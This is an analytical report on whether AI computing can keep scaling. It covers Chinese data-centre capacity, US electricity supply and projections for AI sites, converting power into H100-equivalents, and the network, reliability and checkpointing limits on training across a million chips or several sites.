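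Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI put this at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in early November, but it has fallen to about 5.5% since Colossus 2's latest expansion in Memphis. Horinger has 170 MW of IT power, nearly 14% of Colossus 2's, so it needs about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with about 850 at Colossus 2. Cheap electricity can compensate for this inefficiency, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

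Another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it holds 123,000 H100e and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips, but has switched on only part of it. If the full site had 1 GW of IT power and chips as efficient as Horinger's, it would hold about 480,000 H100e. That is more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026, so the building's size is a poor guide to how much computing Z.ai has.

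DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, also planned at about 1 GW. TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can produce. The order is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, yet it would add only about 80,000 H100e. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to serve users and has no current plans to train models on them.

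A change in US export policy could affect China's capacity faster than new factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that opposes looser controls, calculates that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 is an older chip, and 3 million would be less than a tenth of world sales in 2026 if sales follow the trend.

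## Whether enough electricity can reach the sites

Electricity could hold back data centres in three ways. A country might have too few power plants. It might have enough plants but lack the lines and transformers to bring a gigawatt to a particular site. Or the power might reach the site years after the chips do. A company can build elsewhere if the local grid is congested, or generate its own power if the utility is slow, but a national shortage ends only when someone builds more power plants.

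So far, AI uses a small share of national electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, while American power plants alone produced an average of 477 GW in 2023. Local shares can be much larger because data centres cluster. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, finds that data centres already use more than 25% of Virginia's electricity and could use 41–59% by 2030.

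### How a gigawatt site gets its power

A site on the grid takes electricity from a high-voltage transmission line. Transformers at a nearby substation lower the voltage, and smaller equipment carries the electricity to each building and rack. Epoch AI estimates that about 40% of the site's electricity goes to GPUs. Other server parts, the network, cooling and electrical losses take the rest. Cooling uses the most electricity when the weather is hot, which is also when air conditioning pushes demand on the grid towards its peak.

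Before a utility connects a large customer, it studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the load, and it often has to build new ones. Rather than wait, many developers install their own gas generators and plan to join the grid later. Most of the times below come from Thomas and from Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025).

| Source of power | Time needed | Main obstacles |
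|---|---|---|
| New transmission line | Roughly 10 years | Permits and land |
| Grid connection in northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | Studies, new lines and substations |
| Large, efficient gas plant | 3–4 years from order to operation, but some buyers must wait until the early 2030s for a turbine | Three companies make most large turbines |
| Smaller gas turbines, often based on jet engines | 18–24 months from order to operation | Full order books, air permits |
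| Off-grid solar with batteries and some gas | About 2 years (an estimate) | Land; untried at gigawatt scale |
| Trailer-mounted gas turbines | 2 weeks to install once delivered | Air permits, low efficiency |

Transformers can also take years to arrive. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation by Kauf (2026) for the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists them among the main bottlenecks. Yet the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so their developers must be getting transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment within that time, or ordering them before construction starts.

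Sites with their own generators usually need batteries as well. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, AI servers' demand can swing by more than half of their rated power within a second. Even the fastest gas engines take about seven seconds to reach full output, while batteries respond in milliseconds. At Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, the planned batteries could supply 339 MW, nearly as much power as the 350 MW gas plant beside them. They can smooth out swings and cover short failures, but they can't replace the plant because they would last only two hours at that output.

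A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA estimates that it must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. Sites on the grid normally use diesel generators for backup. A site that started with its own power can use its gas turbines for backup instead once it gets a reliable grid connection.

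### How much electricity data centres may use

The best-known American projection comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works upwards from equipment. Its researchers estimate how many servers and AI chips companies have bought, subtract those that have worn out, and calculate:

electricity used = machines in use × average power of each × hours in the year × PUE

In December 2024 the laboratory projected that data centres would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028. That is 325 to 580 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), up from 176 TWh in 2023, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. The successor report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to 2030. Its central figure for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the earlier range.

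*Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) bases EPRI's latest scenarios on a count of the data centres operating, under construction or announced in each state. Its high scenario therefore depends partly on how many of the announced data centres are built.

| Projection | Covers | Estimate for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | All US data centres | 649 TWh (range 521–843), or 11.8% of US electricity (9.5–15.3%) |
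| Wilson and colleagues | All US data centres | 9–17% of US electricity |
| IEA | All data centres worldwide | 950 TWh, up from 485 TWh in 2025; about 3% of world electricity |

The American and world figures are hard to reconcile. If US data centres used 649 TWh, only about 300 TWh of the IEA's total would be left for the rest of the world. In its 2025 projection, which its latest one closely follows, the IEA expected US data centres to use about 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments.

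The shipment forecast is the weak point of the Berkeley method. It comes from the market research firm IDC, which in successive editions has cut the number of AI chips it expects in 2030 by as much as half while raising its revenue forecast, because buyers now choose fewer and more powerful chips. IDC currently forecasts 19 million chips in 2030. Continuing the 2.5-fold growth in computing sales would require about 65 million chips worldwide, of which 47 million would go to the United States at its recent share. The Berkeley projection therefore assumes that growth will slow.

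Electricity use also depends on how hard the chips work. If AI servers that answer users draw more power when idle and are busy more of the time, the 2030 projection rises from 649 to 782 TWh. This would not require bigger grid connections, because the same machines would use more of the power already available to them. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about half of their connection capacity on average, so 649 TWh a year, or an average of 74 GW, would require 148 GW of connections.

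These projections estimate data centres' demand for electricity, not the most that could be supplied. Smith and colleagues leave out any change in the availability of grid power, but the IEA accounts for shortages and says they make its faster scenarios less likely in the next few years.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, projects the power needed for the largest single training run. The method divides the growth in training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and in the length of runs. With the midpoints of the ranges used in the study, this gives:

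growth in power = 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6 times a year

The largest training run would grow from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The 9 GW machine that Pilz and colleagues projected falls inside the 2030 range. The upper efficiency estimate assumes that efficiency doubles as developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training over five years, though according to the study the full doubling may not be achieved in practice. Without that gain, power would have to grow about 2.7 times a year to keep training compute on trend. The record for power at a single site has grown only 2.3 times a year, so the largest runs would eventually need several sites.

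### Converting gigawatts to H100e

A power forecast limits a computing forecast once one knows how much power each chip needs. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. At a PUE of 1.3, that gives:

IT power = 100 GW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 77 GW

Abilene needs about 810 watts of IT power per H100e. If new chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, those sold in 2026 will need about 580 watts per H100e and those sold in 2030 about 150. The data centres of 2030 will hold a mixture. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years, so the mixture would consist of chips sold from 2026 to 2030. If spending levels off after 2027, the average works out at about 260 watts:

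77 GW ÷ 260 W ≈ 300 million H100e

If sales instead keep growing 2.5-fold, more of the chips will be new and the average will fall to about 200 watts, so the same 100 GW would power 385 million H100e. Efficiency might also improve more slowly. EPRI's study cites a rate of 26% a year for a broad set of GPUs. At that rate, 100 GW would power only about 210 million H100e on the slower spending path.

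Running the calculation backwards gives the facility power each path would require in the United States if the country keeps receiving 72% of the world's AI computing capacity.

| Path for world chip sales | US capacity bought, 2026–2030 | Facility power needed at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending levels off after 2027 | 330 million H100e | 110 GW |
| Sales grow 2.1-fold a year after 2026 | 850 million H100e | 230 GW |
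| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 billion H100e | 380 GW |

The forecast 100 GW would nearly cover the slowest path but only about a quarter of the fastest. Continuing the sales trend would take 380 GW, four fifths of the average output of all American power plants in 2023. If American power ran short, companies could send more chips abroad, but other countries would then have to supply the electricity.

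EPRI's study projected a lower capacity for American AI data centres in 2030, a little over 50 GW. It assumed that the world's AI data centres had 10 GW in 2025 and would grow by 60–70% a year, with half of the capacity in the United States. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is 30 GW, three times as high, partly because the stock of chips tripled during the year. Growth of 60–70% a year from 30 GW would bring the world total to 315–425 GW by the end of 2030.

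### Why electricity might run short first

The clearest sign of a shortage comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which power-plant owners commit to having capacity available in a future year. In July 2026, it bought 138.3 GW of the 139.6 GW offered for the year starting in mid-2028 (PJM, 2026). Even with the supply that some utilities arrange for themselves, PJM was 6.8 GW short of what it needs to meet its reliability standard, which is about as much as six sites the size of Abilene would use.

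The previous auction had also fallen short, by 6.5 GW, the first time the region as a whole had missed the requirement. PJM blamed a surge in data-centre demand and supply-chain problems. The July auction attracted only about 525 MW of new capacity, down from 774 MW in the previous one, according to Utility Dive. PJM still expects a reserve of 14.7% above peak demand, against a target of 20%. It says it may well be able to serve everyone, but with a greater risk of shortages.

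Gas turbines are also scarce. Worldwide orders rose by 70% in 2025. Epoch AI adds up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest makers, and gets more than 200 GW by 2030. The large makers have recently earned 20–40% of their revenue in the United States. If American customers got 30% of the 200 GW, they would have 60 GW. Off-grid sites need spare capacity, so this would support 35 to 46 GW of data centres, assuming utilities bought none of the turbines. Mitsubishi and smaller makers would add to the supply, and rich American buyers could outbid customers in other countries.

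Developers have turned to less conventional suppliers. Crusoe, which built Abilene, ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant. Others have bought engines from ships and old Boeing 747s. Bloom Energy sells fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, but in mid-2026 it could produce only about 1 GW of them a year. Only one of the 59 projects Thomas surveyed planned to use the large, efficient turbines that utilities prefer.

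On-site power has also been slow to appear. About 2 GW was running in mid-2026, and Thomas expects around 3 GW by the end of the year. The total could be 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending mostly on permits. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, most of it in the United States. The top of that range is about a quarter of the 110 GW needed if spending levels off, so the grid would still have to supply most of the rest.

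Local opposition adds to the delays. Of the 21 large AI data centres that Kauf counts as being built in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. In Memphis, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after its gas turbines arrived. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. The company has a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft from the site, and seven of the nine planned deliveries depend on that plant.

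Opposition is more likely to delay particular sites and push developers towards friendlier states than to limit the national total, unless many more states become hostile. The developers of Stargate New Mexico, for example, replaced their planned gas turbines with fuel cells, partly because residents objected. The fuel cells emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide, but they still need gas, and the site still lacks an approved pipeline. In Ohio, a 2025 law lets developers get on-site power plants approved within 45 days without a public hearing.

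Rising electricity prices could spread the opposition to data centres. Wholesale prices in PJM's region rose 76%, and Ostrovsky cites PJM's independent market monitor, which attributed up to a quarter of that rise to the data-centre boom. Some analysts instead blame PJM's demand forecasts. They note that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

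### Why companies might buy their way out

Those who doubt that electricity will stop the build-out point out how little of a data centre's cost it represents. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips cost roughly ten times as much as the power for them. A similar figure follows from the $8.5 billion a year that it costs to own and run a hyperscaler's site with 1 GW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.2 and an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, running the site at full power all year would cost:

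1.2 GW × 8,760 hours × $70 per MWh ≈ $0.7 billion

Electricity would then be about 9% of the annual cost. If its price tripled, the total would rise by about 17%.

Delay is far more expensive. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. Opening a year earlier would bring in more revenue than the site would spend on electricity in a decade. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the risk of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Companies in that position have good reason to pay for inefficient generators.

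The price in PJM's auction reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day. That is about $119 million a year for a one-gigawatt data centre, or around 1% of what it might earn. Data-centre owners could afford many times that price, but the cap keeps them from offering more in the auction. They can instead sign long contracts directly with builders of new power plants, and since June 2026 PJM has been helping to match the two sides. A new plant still takes years to build, so higher payments now would do little to reduce the shortfall in 2028.

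Flexible demand could help sooner, because grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest and have power to spare most of the time. Epoch AI cites a study which found that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%. The cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours a year. With cuts of 1%, the figure would rise to 126 GW. To make the cuts, owners could pause training runs or switch to their own generators.

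Google has agreed to reduce demand at critical times in Indiana and Tennessee. In Texas, a 2025 law allows the grid operator to disconnect large customers when the grid is under stress. PJM has also developed a plan, called Connect and Manage, but technology companies and data-centre owners strongly opposed an earlier version that could have made cuts in demand compulsory. Nobody has tried flexible demand on a scale close to 76 GW, and spare power elsewhere in the country does not help a site whose local line is already at capacity.

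Solar power could add more. Even if US installations stayed at their 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, they would total 200 GW over five years. Because the sun shines for only part of the day, Epoch AI counts this as about 40 GW for data centres. Counting gas, solar and flexible demand, it concludes that the United States can probably meet AI's needs until 2030 and that power problems will add months, not years, to construction.

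That conclusion is reasonable for the 100 GW of demand it assumes. It fits the path on which spending levels off, although several of the sources would have to deliver most of what Epoch AI hopes for. It gives little support to the faster paths. At 230 or 380 GW, companies would need large amounts of new generation at the same time as everyone else. Smith and colleagues calculate that other users will account for two thirds of the growth in US electricity demand up to 2030. Paying more can get one company its turbines sooner, but not the whole industry.

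### Memphis and Ohio: running capacity and plans

SpaceXAI's sites in the Memphis area are the best example of using on-site generation to start sooner. The company brought in trailer-mounted generators in June 2024 and had its first GPUs running by early September. By mid-2026, Colossus 1 and 2 had 1,498 MW of gas turbines in operation, three quarters of the on-site power that Thomas found running at American data centres.

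That is roughly what the two sites needed. Colossus 1 draws about 300 MW, and the 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 in June would come to 1.1–1.3 GW with cooling. The turbines alone therefore left little or none of the spare capacity the IEA recommends, so the sites had to rely on the grid and batteries for more of their reserve.

Morales (2026) reported in September that SpaceXAI would add 660,000 GPUs that year, bringing its fleet to nearly 1.44 million, and was building a 1.2 GW power plant to run the fleet. Figures in SpaceX's filing imply about 2.15 kW of IT power per GPU. At that rate, the added GPUs would need 1.4 GW, or 1.7 to 2 GW with cooling, so the new plant could not run them all by itself. Epoch AI's estimate of power at Colossus 2 rose by 300 MW between June and late November, enough for about 140,000 GPUs. If all the added GPUs are going there, most had not started running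 by late November.

OpenAI's campus in Ohio is still almost entirely a plan. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August 2026 with SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that will build and own the site. The project includes at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, compared with about 7 GW at the largest existing US power plant. Nvidia is financially backing the first 4.25 GW of data-centre capacity.

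SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines. That is about $3.7 billion per gigawatt, or an eighth of the $30 billion that a gigawatt of AI data centre typically costs. A project of this kind can clearly afford a new power plant, but it will still take years to complete. The first 800 MW of computing capacity is due in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. If capacity is added at a steady pace, the campus would have a little over 5 GW in 2030, so a forecast for that year should count only about half of the planned total.

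## Whether a million chips can work as one machine

A site's peak performance is the same whether its chips work on one problem or a million separate ones. But the chips in a single training run must constantly exchange results, so they spend part of their time waiting. Heise online pointed out that the actual speed of Oracle's Zettascale10 depends partly on the delays between its systems.

Running chips as one machine gets harder as their number grows, because each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data and because one is more likely to fail and stop the others. Meta has published detailed measurements from training on about 100,000 GPUs, but the evidence for a million is mostly calculations, simulations and company statements.

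### Four ways to split the work

In each training step, the chips use one batch of text to calculate how every parameter should change (the gradient), then update the parameters. A single H100 would need about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B this way, so developers split the work among many chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, list four methods and calculate how much data each one sends:

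| Method | What developers divide | What the chips send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch; each group of chips holds a full copy of the model | Gradients, about two numbers per parameter for each copy | Once per batch |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices within a layer | Partial results for every token | Several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | Each token's intermediate results | At every boundary between groups of layers |
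| Expert parallelism | Blocks of parameters (experts), of which each token uses only a few | Each token's intermediate results | Whenever the next expert is on another chip |

Pipeline parallelism has an extra cost. The chips that hold the later layers must wait for the earlier ones to finish, so developers cut the batch into pieces and send them through one after another. With a simple schedule:

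idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

When a model is split into 16 stages and each batch into 16 pieces, the chips sit idle 48% of the time. With 64 pieces, this falls to 19%. Better schedules can remove nearly all the idle time, but they still need about twice as many pieces as stages. This is one reason large clusters need large batches.

Developers usually combine several of these methods and keep the most demanding traffic on the fastest links. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained Llama 3, describes tensor parallelism within each server and data parallelism across the whole network. Data parallelism tolerates delays better because chips can send gradients while they are still calculating.

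GPUs can exchange data much faster within a rack than between racks. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each GPU at the company's Fairwater sites can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the other 71 in its rack, counting both directions. That is 900 gigabytes a second each way, nine times the 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) a second it can send between racks.

Delays also grow with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's network, a message to another rack in the same zone of a building takes 7 times as long as one within a rack. A message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and one to another building takes 30 times as long. If every GPU sent data to other zones or buildings at once, the links between them could carry only about 36% of it.

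A rough calculation for Llama 3 shows why a network that suits 16,000 GPUs may be too slow for a million. Meta used 16,384 H100s, arranged as 128 copies of the model with 128 GPUs each, and batches of up to 16 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 405 billion parameters × 16 million tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 operations per batch

At the 41% utilisation Meta achieved, the arithmetic takes about 6 seconds. If each number in the gradient takes 2 bytes, each GPU must also receive about 13 gigabytes, which would take 0.13 seconds at 800 gigabits a second.

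If Meta had used 64 times as many GPUs, about a million, to run 64 times as many copies on the same batch, the arithmetic would have taken only 0.09 seconds. The exchange would have taken longer, because each GPU would still have had to receive 13 gigabytes. Meta saw a mild version of this effect when it expanded the cluster from 8,000 to 16,000 GPUs without enlarging the batch, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.

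### The limits from bandwidth and delay

A developer with more chips would normally train a larger model on larger batches, which gives each chip more to do between exchanges of data. To find out how far this scaling can continue, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that tries every way of splitting a training run across a cluster and picks the fastest. In their main case, the run lasts three months on H100 servers with eight GPUs each, and the training data contains 20 tokens per model parameter.

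They found that in runs of more than about 2 × 10^28 operations, the cluster achieves less than 80% of the utilisation that a single GPU can sustain. This threshold is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For sparse models, which use only some of their experts for each token, it is 7 × 10^28.

Today's sites cannot reach these limits. Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100e, would perform about 9 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Pilz and colleagues projected a system for 2030 as fast as 20 million H100s. Under the same assumptions, it would perform 1.2 × 10^29 operations, so it would need a better network than the one in the study.

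A developer can still train faster by adding chips after bandwidth becomes a problem, though each new chip contributes less. Delay sets a firmer limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed a model with 100 layers, each of which needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. However many chips share a multiplication, they estimated that it takes at least 9 microseconds, about half for starting the calculation and half for the network. With batches of 4 million tokens, the limit follows in a few steps:

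time per batch = 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

batches in 90 days = 7.8 million seconds ÷ 3.6 milliseconds ≈ 2.2 billion

training data = 2.2 billion × 4 million ≈ 8.6 × 10^15 tokens

model size = 8.6 × 10^15 ÷ 20 ≈ 4.3 × 10^14 parameters

operations = 6 × 4.3 × 10^14 × 8.6 × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^31

Adding chips can't make this run any larger. The figure falls within Sevilla and colleagues' range of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 for the same kind of limit.

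The result is sensitive to the assumptions because the batch size, the delay and the number of layers all enter as squares. Doubling the batch raises the limit fourfold, and so does halving the delay or the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore treat the estimate as good only to within a factor of 10 or 100. They also tested how different assumptions change the point at which utilisation falls for dense models:

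| Assumption | Operations at which utilisation falls |
|---|---|
| H100 servers and network as sold | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| Every GPU linked as fast as those in one server | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Standard hardware, but useful batch size grows much faster with training compute | 3 × 10^33 |

The last row assumes that batch size grows with roughly the cube root of training compute, a rule from DeepSeek's researchers, while the main case uses the sixth root. Larger batches help only until the gradient is accurate enough. How quickly this limit on useful batch size rises with the size of the run matters more than any of the hardware improvements in the table.

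### What newer hardware and larger batches have changed

Faster links help only if they improve more than the chips do. From the A100 to the H100, Nvidia's servers became about three times as fast at arithmetic, but the network between them became only twice as fast. The study's limit for dense models was therefore lower on H100s than on A100s, where it was 3 × 10^28. The GPUs at Fairwater have twice the network speed of those H100s and 2.5 times the computing speed, so the ratio of network speed to computing speed has fallen slightly further.

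The larger change is in how many chips share fast links. A GB200 rack connects 72, compared with eight in a typical H100 server. Google's TPU 8t, its latest training chip, comes in groups of 9,600 with twice the chip-to-chip bandwidth of the previous generation, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Larger groups let developers use more tensor parallelism without sending its traffic over the slower network. This brings current systems closer to the case in which every GPU has a fast link, where the limit was 4 × 10^29.

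Newer research also suggests that much larger batches can work. For a sparse run of 5 × 10^28 operations, the main formula in the 2024 study gives a batch of roughly 130 million tokens. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, extrapolates later experiments by Bergsma and colleagues to a run of the same size and gets 1.1 billion. A batch eight times as large would raise the limit from delay about 70-fold. But the 1.1 billion figure is an extrapolation far beyond current practice. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used batches of at most 63 million tokens.

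Cloud companies have also redesigned their networks. In many large networks, a message between distant racks passes through three layers of switches, but Oracle removed one layer for Zettascale10. Each GPU's network card connects to several switches, each on a separate network called a plane. If one plane fails or becomes congested, traffic moves to the others and the job can continue without a restart. *Oracle adds AI networking upgrades to Acceleron* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in October Oracle added features that affect how AI jobs respond to network faults.

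Zettascale10's buildings stand within a radius of two kilometres. Light takes about 20 microseconds to travel through four kilometres of optical fibre from one side to the other, twice the delay that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed for a whole multiplication, so developers would want to keep tensor parallelism within the racks even on such a compact campus. Microsoft built Fairwater in Atlanta with two storeys partly to shorten the cables.

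Google makes the strongest claim about scale. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*, describe a network that links 134,000 TPUs and say that training can scale almost linearly to a million. They give no utilisation figures for a run of that size. DataCentreNews reports that the same network design supports 80,000 Nvidia GPUs in one data centre and up to 960,000 in all.

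### How often a large cluster breaks down

Every training step needs results from all the chips, so a single failure usually stops the whole job. If chips fail independently of one another, the average time between interruptions is:

time between interruptions = chip-hours per interruption ÷ number of chips

Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and network, causes an interruption once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A job on 16,000 chips would then stop about every 3 hours. On 100,000 chips it would stop every 30 minutes, and on a million, every 3 minutes.

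This assumed rate is close to the one Meta recorded while training Llama 3. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the company had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours, and 47 planned ones. Hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory caused 72, and network switches and cables caused 35.

Other records give different rates. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports over 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 A100s. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a similar rate, one failure every 7.9 hours, for Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a newer Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, and estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. The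 table applies each rate to all three cluster sizes, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Record | Chip-hours per interruption | 16,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 GPUs | 8,300 | 31 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 51,000 | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Newer Meta job, 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 5.2 hours | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
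| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 1.9 hours | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

Reliability per chip improved tenfold between OPT-175B and the 32,000-GPU job, partly because Meta's team fixed particular faults and removed unreliable GPUs quickly. Faulty GPU arithmetic fell from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth most common. But the estimate for 100,000 GPUs implies almost three times as many failures per chip as at 32,000. Very large clusters may be less reliable per chip, perhaps because they need more switches and cables.

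The failure rate depends on the number of physical chips, not on H100e. Abilene's 1.02 million H100e come from 400,000 GPUs, so at the rates from the last three jobs in the table, one job using all of them would stop every 4 to 12 minutes. A million H100e would take only about 110,000 Rubins. Faster chips therefore reduce failures for the same computing capacity, if each chip doesn't fail much more often than its predecessor.

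### Checkpoints, spares and partial restarts

Developers limit the damage from a failure by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and the other data needed to continue training. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine and restart from the latest checkpoint. Many keep spare machines ready. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open model on 60 servers, with another four in reserve.

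Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. A common rule of thumb gives the best interval:

time between checkpoints ≈ √(2 × time to save × time between interruptions)

If saving takes 10 seconds and failures come every 3.1 hours, the best interval between saves is about 8 minutes, and the job loses about 4% of its time to saving and repeated work. If failures come every 3 minutes, the best interval is one minute, and the loss rises to about a third. Restarting after each failure takes additional time.

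These methods work well on clusters of up to about 32,000 GPUs. Meta spent over 90% of elapsed time on useful training with Llama 3, and 95–97% on its 32,000-GPU job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

At 100,000 GPUs, the time needed to restart becomes the main problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting took up to 10 minutes, even after much work to shorten it. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could also take several minutes, compared with the usual 20 seconds. With a failure every 18 minutes:

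useful share = (18 − 10) ÷ 18 ≈ 44%

Their solution uses the copies of the model that data parallelism already creates. They divided the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each holding one full copy. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others continue to train. The returning group fetches the latest parameters from a healthy group during one training step and contributes a gradient of zero at the end of that step. All the groups then have the same parameters again.

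In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the useful share to 80%. Each group trains on less data while it recovers, which could affect the model's quality. The researchers found no significant loss, but they tested this on only 256 GPUs.

The method would still be too slow for a million chips. At the rates from the last three jobs in the table, failures would come every 1.8 to 5 minutes, so a 3-minute delay would take up most or all of the time between them. To spend 90% of its time training, a million-chip job would need either delays of about 10 to 30 seconds or chips several times more reliable.

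Another approach is to give several groups of machines the same work, so that training can continue if some fail. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, simulated this for clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs. Their method shortened training by 40–50% compared with ordinary duplication, but the GPUs had to do two to three times as much computing. A cluster running this way could have less than half of its peak performance available for new work.

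A damaged chip can produce wrong numbers without stopping the job or giving an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta traced six of the Llama 3 interruptions to this cause, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). At Llama 3's rate, a million chips would have one such interruption every three and a half hours. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days.

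### Training across several sites

When one location can't supply enough power, a developer can spread a training run over several sites. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks for this purpose. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) proposes the term "distributed training" for runs that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, which Epoch AI calls "decentralised training".

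Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. If a 100-layer model had to wait for a message over that distance at each of its 400 multiplications, the delays would add 2 seconds to every batch. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within each site and use data parallelism between sites, so the sites need to exchange gradients only once per batch.

Epoch AI worked through an example of a cluster with 10 GW of computing at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The cluster would train a 72-trillion-parameter model on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days. It would process the tokens in 1.8 million batches of 1.1 billion, each taking about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wanted the exchange between sites to add no more than 5%, or about 0.25 seconds, to each batch.

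Light would need 24 milliseconds to cover the network. Sending the gradients would add 0.19 seconds, since at 16 bits per parameter each link would have to carry about 1.15 × 10^15 bits per batch at 6 petabits a second. The total of about 0.22 seconds meets the target. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

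The result depends heavily on the batch size. With DeepSeek-V3's batch size of 63 million tokens, the same cluster would finish each batch in about 0.27 seconds. A 0.22-second exchange would then add 80% to the training time unless it could overlap with the arithmetic. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the 24 milliseconds of light travel time would still add 9%. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus when they can get one, because a spread-out network has more points of failure and needs permits in many places.

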